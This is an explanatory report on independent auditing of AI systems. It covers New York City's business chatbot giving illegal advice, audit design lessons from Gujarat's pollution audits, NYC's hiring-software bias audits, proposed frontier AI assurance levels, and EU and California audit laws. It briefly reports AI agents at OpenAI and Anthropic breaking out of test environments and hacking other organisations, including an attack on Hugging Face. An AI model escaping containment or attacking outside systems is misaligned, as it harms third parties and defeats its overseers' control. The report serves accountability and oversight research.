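### New York City's chatbot for businesses

Reporters could check New York City's business chatbot because anyone could use it and the city's laws are public. The city launched it in October 2023 to give business owners what a press release called "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages, THE CITY (2024) reported. That newsroom and The Markup tested the chatbot with questions in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse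 cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and officials added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice. They improved some answers and seem to have limited which questions it would answer. Outsiders could see some of these changes by questioning it again, and readers who did so after the first report kept getting wrong answers.

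The chatbot was still running when the Adams administration ended. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving in a budget with a $12 billion gap. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and brought it to his attention. The reporters had needed no special access to show that the chatbot gave illegal advice, but only the city could shut it down, which it had done by 4 February, nearly two years after the first report.

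Like other outside tests, this one could not show how many restaurant owners had asked about tips or what the chatbot had told them, which could be learned only from the city's logs.

### What the company's log would show

In these three cases, one customer with a screenshot, a group of angry users and two newsrooms each showed that a chatbot had given wrong answers, but none of them measured how often. To estimate that, an outsider would need a random sample of the chatbot's real conversations and the policies that applied on the day of each one. Companies change their policies, so a current web page may not show what applied at the time of the chat.

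Complaints to the company, an ombudsman or a regulator can't measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers. Customers complain only when they suspect an answer is wrong and think it's worth disputing, and complaints could rise after a case like Moffatt's just because more customers save their chats.

Much of this checking would be easier for Air Canada than the Michigan researchers' work was. The researchers had to work out from medical records who had sepsis, a question on which experts disagree. Air Canada had a written rule on its website to check answers against. If it kept the chats, it could have searched them for "90 days", counted the customers who got the wrong answer, and offered refunds to those who had paid full fare. This search would miss errors worded differently, but a reviewer could find many of them by reading a random sample.

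An outsider with access to the log could do the same work. Companies have some good reasons to refuse access, since support chats contain names, travel plans and payment problems, and removing those details takes effort. A less admirable reason is that each error an outsider finds may mean the company owes a refund. Proposals to open logs to inspection have to address both the privacy concerns and the financial motive.

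## What makes an audit independent, and what audits have found

An airline could let an outside auditor check its chatbot by sharing a random sample of customer conversations under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing them.

In an audit, the auditor checks a system against stated criteria and reports the findings. Here the criteria are the airline's fare rules, and the auditor has access to a sample of chats. Even an accurate audit may change nothing without a consequence, which in this case is refunds for misled customers.

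People also use the word "audit" for weaker checks. An outside test, such as the broadcasters' study of news answers, has criteria and a report, but the testers see only what the public can see. A certification is a statement that a product or organisation met a standard. It may rest on a thorough audit, but the public often sees only the certificate. In a consultancy review, the client chooses the questions and decides whether to share the answers.

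### Who controls the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still produce a misleading report if the organisation being audited controls the work. In the auditee-pays model, that organisation chooses and pays the auditor. It has a reason to avoid strict auditors, so those who want more clients are encouraged to be lenient.

Agreeing the fee in advance protects an auditor's independence only a little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor may still think future work depends on favourable findings. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. That limit would be hard to keep to in AI because there are so few leading developers.

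Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays the assessor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

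Who controls an audit's scope can matter as much as who pays for it. If the airline hands over only chats about baggage, even an honest auditor will miss every wrong answer about refunds. The auditor therefore needs to choose the sample, follow up anything suspicious and set the definitions, as the Michigan researchers did when they tested Epic's sepsis model.

A company that can block publication of an audit can also commission three and release only the most favorable. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of AI models generally work under confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes do not name the evaluators.

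Finally, somebody has to check the auditor. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to check the auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Whoever checks the auditor also needs their own evidence, as the Post Office's Horizon case showed.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of changing most of these arrangements at once. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator.

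The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

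The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

1. **Random assignment:** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
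3. **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

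Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings that the colleges checked falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention than much lower ones. The new system cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were more truthful under the new system, which gave them better incentives, than under the old one, so the improvement does not seem to come from the new system attracting more honest firms.

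The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could even cut off their electricity.

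The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, an assigned auditor might not take them.

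The new system did not make more factories submit an audit. In both groups, roughly three factories in ten submitted none in a given year, although some of these had closed or were not actually eligible.

### How much of this applies to AI

Auditors of AI systems have the same conflict of interest, but their work could be easier to back-check. A factory's emissions may change between visits, whereas a second auditor can score the same saved chats as the first. Even a modest rate of rechecking makes habitual cheating risky. If each falsified result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked.

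Paying an auditor a bonus for matching a second auditor works best when there is a clear right answer, as with a fare rule or a legal citation. If the auditors are judging whether a chatbot is politically balanced, the bonus might lead the first to guess what the second will say.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, mostly in a handful of organisations. Many more people could probably check an airline chatbot's conversations against the airline's fare rules.

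The larger difference is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's factories had a regulator that could close them, while at many companies that use chatbots, nobody checks the chatbots' answers. AI developers mostly let evaluators in voluntarily and can refuse them next time. More truthful audits might therefore change less in AI than they did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

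### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City passed the first law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software and began enforcing it in July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

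The audit compares outcomes across race and sex categories. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each category and divides it by the highest share. The result is the category's impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 180 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9.

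US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might be liable under other discrimination laws.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers or auditors had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web addresses.

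Many of the audits provided little information about real hiring. Some used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and others lacked the race or sex of many applicants. Missing data can easily change the result. If the tool in the example above had also screened 200 women who did not state their sex, and had advanced 40 of them, the true rate for women would be 220 out of 600, or about 37%, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.73. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule.

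The law also does little to help the auditor inspect a tool. Employers usually lease the software, so neither they nor their auditor can normally examine the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

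For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have sent notices by email or posted an audit that the students didn't find. But an employer can also use such software and decide that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider usually can't tell these cases apart. The study calls this "null compliance".

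The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city counts a tool if its output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that relies mainly on a tool's score therefore needs an audit. But only the employer knows how much weight the score had, so another employer could use the same software, say that interviews count for more, and publish nothing.

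This discretion also skews the published audits. In the reports the students found, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a bad audit could help someone bring such a lawsuit.

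The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in 32 cases they reviewed. The Comptroller's auditors, in effect rechecking that work, found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. The difference suggests that the city's own count of violations was far too low.

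The city relied largely on complaints to find violations but received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would help only applicants who knew they had something to report. The Comptroller's office said in its newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know AI is screening them and that the city struggled to spot violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

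The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stronger enforcement could catch employers who plainly ignore the law. It would be less effective against employers who say the software's score was only a minor factor, unless the city can inspect hiring records.

### A plan for auditing the leading AI developers

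Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still give the wrong impression. A company may protect the public version of a model well while its staff use a riskier version internally. It may also change the instructions or filters around a model after the audit, so that the findings no longer apply.

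They set out four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions put to several versions of a system, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
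| 2: Moderate | Several months or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Full access for several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

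The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if investment began soon.

One of the first level 1 audits, in their view, was a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They also report that government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

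Deep access could expose the company's trade secrets or its users' data. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on monitored devices or at the company's offices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. The company should not be able to watch the tests, or it could train its models to pass them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should infer that the missing evidence would be unfavorable, as the tribunal did when Air Canada left out evidence.

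Brundage and colleagues recommend no single way of paying for audits, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They do say that level 3 audits should not depend on the audited company's money. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up approving them without proper scrutiny, and suggest that insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they can also protect themselves by excluding AI from their policies, and some already do.

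Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and might gain from a rule requiring more audits. That doesn't make their analysis wrong, but someone without such an interest should also examine whether the benefits justify the costs.

Even a very good frontier audit would miss most of the errors that lawyers, reporters and customers have exposed. The proposal for these audits leaves out companies that only use other developers' models, such as an airline that uses one for its support chatbot. It also leaves out self-driving cars, which are not general-purpose systems, and errors that do little harm. Its example of a minor error is invented citations in a book about machine learning.

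### What the European Commission can demand

A public authority with legal powers can audit an AI system without the company's permission. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying when the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so the company does not choose the evaluator.

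The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its best-known use of these powers concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and in early December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

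The case may also show how far the powers reach. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some legal experts doubt that it applies. As in New York, a dispute over what the law covers could determine whether anyone is allowed to investigate. But the Commission can decide for itself whether the Act applies and defend that decision in court, whereas New York largely left the decision to employers.

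Developers can also agree to outside evaluation by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

### Whether audits create false confidence

A weak audit can do harm if it leads people to stop looking for problems. The audits required by New York's law on hiring software cover only race and sex, often with incomplete data, and companies do not have to pass them. Yet when the law took effect, one news outlet described it as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the audits could not do.

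Bad audits mislead some people more than others. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the old audits were unreliable, and the regulator barely reviewed them. The main harm was that an expensive system gave the regulator almost no useful information. A job applicant who reads that a tool has had an independent bias audit lacks that inside knowledge, so is much easier to mislead.

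Financial auditors have a similar problem, called the expectations gap. Much of the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise far less. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its assurance level and assumptions, and that its conclusions be withdrawn or downgraded when the system changes in an important way. This should help insurers and large customers, who have experts to read the report, but it may do little for people who see only the word "audited".

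The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that audit design matters, because it removed most of the false passes while keeping the same pollution limits and many of the same audit firms. New York's law has no random assignment, central payment or routine back-checks, so its poor results are weak evidence against audits that have them. Nobody seems to have tried all three together on AI yet.

Even the reformed audits in Gujarat wrongly passed about 6% of readings. Auditors of AI systems could make similar mistakes, so their reports should include an estimate of their error rate, which a second auditor can calculate by rechecking a random sample of the work.

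## Ways to extend independent checking to newsrooms, customer service and other fields

Gujarat already required its factories to submit a yearly audit, so the reformers only had to make the audits honest. Airlines, newspapers and most other organisations that use AI don't have to submit one. Anyone setting up outside checks in those fields would have to create most of the five conditions for exposing an error.

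The table sets six possible designs against those conditions and shows what each would supply if a country adopted it alone.

| Design | Outsider sees the output | Reference record | Affordable check | Gain for the checker | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection of logs | Yes | Only if the company keeps its old policies | If somebody funds it | Yes, a fee | Only if a regulator can act |
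| Rewards for finding errors | No | No | No | Yes | Partly: the company has to answer |
| Compulsory incident reports with a public register | Only errors the company knows about | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal protection for testers | Only answers to their own questions | No | Partly: it removes a legal risk | No | No |
| Public reference records | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Licensed verification organisations | Only if a company hires one | No | No | Yes, a fee | Only if the law requires audits |

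Some combinations of measures would fill the gaps. For example, an airline's customer service chat would have all five if an inspector read a random sample of the chats, the airline kept dated copies of its fare rules, and a regulator could order refunds.

### Rewards for people who find errors

Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. AI companies offer them too, but mostly for break-ins and leaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 96 had no reporting channel and only 48 mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the policies that addressed such problems, 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model by questioning it), but only 17% accepted reports of hallucinations.

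The study left out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, such as airlines. An airline could define a bounty more easily than a developer, because its rules are written down. It might pay $50 to the first person who shows that the chatbot contradicted a particular fare rule.

A $50 bounty would hardly change what ordinary customers do. For the customer with the $100 refund, it raises the expected gain from an hour of checking from $2.50 to $3.75. But a hobbyist could ask the chatbot 30 questions in that hour. If 2% of the answers are wrong and the hobbyist recognises 90% of the errors, the expected reward is 30 × 0.02 × 0.9 × $50 = $27. Bounties would therefore mainly attract people who test chatbots for fun or money, and these people would find errors only in the answers to questions they thought to ask.

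They would also send in a lot of bad reports, especially now that AI can write them. Suppose only 5% of the reports an airline receives are valid, and each report takes 15 minutes to assess. Staff would spend five hours for each real error they found. That is almost as productive as reading random chats, which would take a little over four hours per error if each chat took five minutes to read and 2% contained an error. If only 1% of reports were valid, however, each error would take 25 hours to find, and the airline would probably close the scheme. It can reduce this time by requiring a transcript, a date and the rule that the answer contradicts, and by ignoring people who repeatedly send junk.

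People who find a flaw in an AI model often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so the finder has to fill in a separate form for each developer.

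FLARE-AI replaces these with one form with six required fields. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. The form then skips irrelevant questions and can send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. It accepts every kind of flaw, an approach that draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others about reporting flaws in general-purpose AI.

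OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, and a demonstration version is online. Longpre and colleagues leave for later the question of whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It may also do little for an airline's customers, because the fault may lie in the airline's own instructions to the chatbot or in an outdated web page, and a report to the model's developer would not fix either.

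### Legal protection for testers

People who test a chatbot on a large scale may break its terms of service. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes tests in which software put questions to chatbots through the same web pages that the public uses. The researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, but they warn that the terms may forbid such automation even for research. A small charity could manage a test of 3,000 questions, which would take 60 hours at that pace, but it could not easily afford a lawsuit for breaking the terms.

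In the United States, the Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Companies can still sue testers or close their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, an early proposal for a "safe harbor", or promise of protection, pointed out that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over who counted as acting in good faith. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

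In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers who adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith AI testers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if someone else makes a legal claim. The promise is voluntary and covers only systems that the customer owns or controls. An airline that rents its chatbot could adopt the promise and still leave testers exposed to a claim by the supplier.

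A legal safe harbor matters most for large automated tests. A reporter who types 20 questions about refunds runs little legal risk, and no one needed a safe harbor for the test of this kind that New York City's business chatbot failed.

### Incident registers and public records

The United States already requires reports of automated vehicle crashes and of harm from medical devices. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but a chatbot's wrong answer about baggage is unlikely to qualify. A register for customer service would need a lower threshold, such as any wrong answer that led the company to pay compensation or change its chatbot.

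If such a register had required Air Canada to publish its employee's admission to Moffatt, other passengers who had asked the chatbot the same question could have checked their own chats a year before the tribunal's decision.

However, companies can only report errors they know about, and a duty to report gives them a reason not to look. Random inspections would counter this, because a company that had reported nothing would have to explain why if inspectors found dozens of errors.

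Public reference records probably cost the least of the six designs. An airline could keep every past version of its fare rules online, with the dates each applied. Governments could require consultants to supply a link or copy for every source they cite, which would have exposed the invented book in Deloitte's Australian report before publication. But publishing a record doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, as the fake references in biomedical papers showed.

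### California's independent verification organisations

California has gone furthest in deciding who may audit AI, but it requires few audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 into law on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

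Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to use AI in California. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a check of whether a chatbot gets refund rules right might not count. IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but not on their findings. The law does give companies one reason to volunteer, because an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system.

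The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes several failed attempts to make audits compulsory. Three other bills lost their audit requirements in later versions, and Newsom vetoed a fourth bill. Business groups had objected that AI auditors had no common standards or professional discipline. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit. If that is right, the two laws remove a reason for not requiring audits, and a later legislature could require them.

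Other states have taken different approaches. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Illinois now requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers. Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, reports that Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot with up to five approved verifiers.

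| Place | Measure | Stage | Does it make audits compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Criteria for IVOs and a registry of auditors | Signed September 2026 | No |
| Illinois | Yearly audits, with published summaries | Signed 2026 | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Virginia | Study of IVOs | Signed April 2026 | No |
| Connecticut | Pilot with a few verifiers | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | No |
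| US Congress | Federal licences for IVOs | Discussion draft, June 2026 | It would, twice a year, for large frontier developers |

None of these would send an inspector to an airline. The compulsory audits are for companies that build the most advanced models.

#### Whether the industry would control its checkers

SB 813 keeps the auditee-pays model by letting an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The working groups that advise on the bill's criteria must include engineers from AI companies. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, though it also prohibits audits by anyone whose interests would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

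Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. A voluntary scheme places very little burden on a developer, though OpenAI's support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

One argument for the laws is that auditors already depend on developers, and banning that dependence outright might leave nobody to do the work. The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Few non-profits could have paid for that much computing themselves.

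Once California has a registry, it could reduce the risk by drawing auditors from it at random, paying them a fixed fee from a levy, and having a second auditor recheck some of the work, as the Gujarat experiment did. The registry will also cost money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations estimated in *AB 1405* (2025) that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

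### How to inspect an airline's chatbot

No public body seems to inspect random samples of companies' support chats yet. The nearest precedent comes from a copyright lawsuit by news organisations against OpenAI. OpenAI offered to search its ChatGPT logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations. The court rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a second judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

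Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied the first judge on privacy. The sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the other side could use the material. The other side wanted the logs to find copied journalism, not wrong answers, and the public will not see them. But the case shows that outsiders can examine private chats without letting the company choose which ones.

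An inspection of an airline's chatbot could borrow from this as follows.

To draw the sample, the inspector takes the complete list of chats from a given period and has a computer pick some at random. An airline could cheat by deleting chats first, so the inspector also poses as a customer in 50 chats and checks that they are all in the log. If the airline had deleted 5% of its chats at random, the probability that at least one of the 50 was missing would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An airline is more likely to delete chats in which its chatbot gave a wrong answer, so the 50 should include some of these.

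Software masks names, contact details, booking references and card numbers before the inspector reads anything. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank already masks identifiers in its support chats for its own use, and limits who can read the chats and for how long. Masking does not make people anonymous. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot that helps people reflect, found no direct identifiers in 17,930 turns of conversation, but schools, employers and relatives' first names could still identify people. The researchers therefore paraphrased conversations instead of quoting them and kept full transcripts within the team.

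The airline's inspector should also read the chats on the airline's computers. Travel dates and fare types have to stay in the transcripts, because without them nobody can tell whether the answer was right. Some passengers will object to a stranger reading about a death in their family, even with the names removed. Reading only 3,000 chats out of a million limits the intrusion, and passengers whose chats contain errors may get money back.

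A chatbot's answer counts as an error if it contradicts the policy in force that day and a customer who relied on it could lose money or a right. It still counts if the chatbot linked to the correct page, because the tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada rejected that defence. The inspector counts errors in the customer's favour separately and leaves out chats that contain no statement about policy. A second inspector scores some of the same chats without seeing the first inspector's scores.

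All airlines pay a small levy to the regulator, which assigns the inspector and pays them a fixed fee. The inspected airline gets two weeks to point out factual mistakes in the draft report but can't block its publication. The regulator publishes the error rate, the sample size and the kinds of error. It can then order the airline to search its whole log for each wrong rule and repay the customers who relied on one.

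A regulator could start with refund rules alone. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) looked at fifty older oversight mechanisms, such as football referees and stock exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule at a single point.

#### How many chats to read

It takes far fewer chats to discover that a chatbot makes errors than to measure how often. If a share p of the chats contain an error, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

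1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To find the sample size for a 95% chance directly:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

An inspector who reads 299 chats and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%, provided they would recognise any error. An inspector who misses one in five errors would catch them in only 0.8% of chats if the true rate were 1%, so they would need to read about 373 chats without finding an error to be equally confident.

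To estimate the rate within a margin of E either way, with 95% confidence, the inspector needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

To measure an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, the inspector would need to check 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005², or about 3,010 chats. The inspector would expect to find around 60 errors and could report a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many chats.

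The size of the airline barely affects how many chats the inspector needs to sample. If the log held 100,000 chats instead of several million, the inspector would still need more than 2,900. Rare subjects are a bigger problem. If one chat in 1,000 is about bereavement fares, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them, too few for a useful estimate of the error rate on that subject. The inspector can sample extra chats on rare subjects and report their error rate separately, then weight them by their actual share of all chats when calculating the overall rate.

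#### Whether it is worth the cost

Reading 3,000 chats at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If an inspector costs $60 an hour and a second reader rechecks a fifth of the sample, the reading costs about $18,000, compared with at least $300,000 for the lightest audit of a frontier developer. Masking the data and settling disputes would add to the $18,000.

Suppose the chatbot answers a million policy questions a year and gets 2% wrong, and a quarter of those 20,000 wrong answers each cost a customer $20. Customers would lose $100,000 a year. The reading would pay for itself if it led the airline to prevent a fifth of those losses.

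A company with 10,000 chats a year would need nearly as large a sample, but its customers would lose only about $1,000. Full inspections therefore make sense for large companies. For small ones, a regulator could read 300 chats, or pool the chats of several companies that use the same chatbot supplier.

### Checking quotations in newsrooms

Press councils mostly wait for complaints. A council could instead pick published articles at random and check every quotation in them, starting with those taken from speeches, reports and other articles. It could check these without the newspaper's help because the sources are public.

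Even a small sample can expose a writer who habitually invents quotations. A checker who picked five of Peter Vandermeersch's 53 newsletter posts at random would have had about an 83% chance of including at least one of the 15 with faulty quotations. A council would therefore benefit from checking a few articles by each writer, including senior ones.

To check a quote from an interview, the checker has to ask for a recording or notes, or contact the person quoted. When an article appears, newspapers could automatically email everyone quoted in it the exact words attributed to them. This would reach people who, like Emily Bell, might otherwise not see the article.

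Notices would have some faults. A politician may disown an accurate quotation that has become embarrassing, so the editor should check the recording before accepting a denial. A reporter who invents a person can also invent an email address, so the newspaper should look up some of the addresses independently.

Neither scheme should apply its usual checks to confidential sources. An automatic email to a source would create a record that could identify them, and a press council that held sources' names would be an obvious target for hackers and courts. An editor who already knows the source could confirm having seen the notes, but that is not independent verification and leaves a gap. For example, the quotation that first caught a reporter's attention in Steven Rosenbaum's book was from an anonymous researcher. The council could at least publish how many quotations it could not check because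 the source was confidential, which would make heavy use of the exemption visible.

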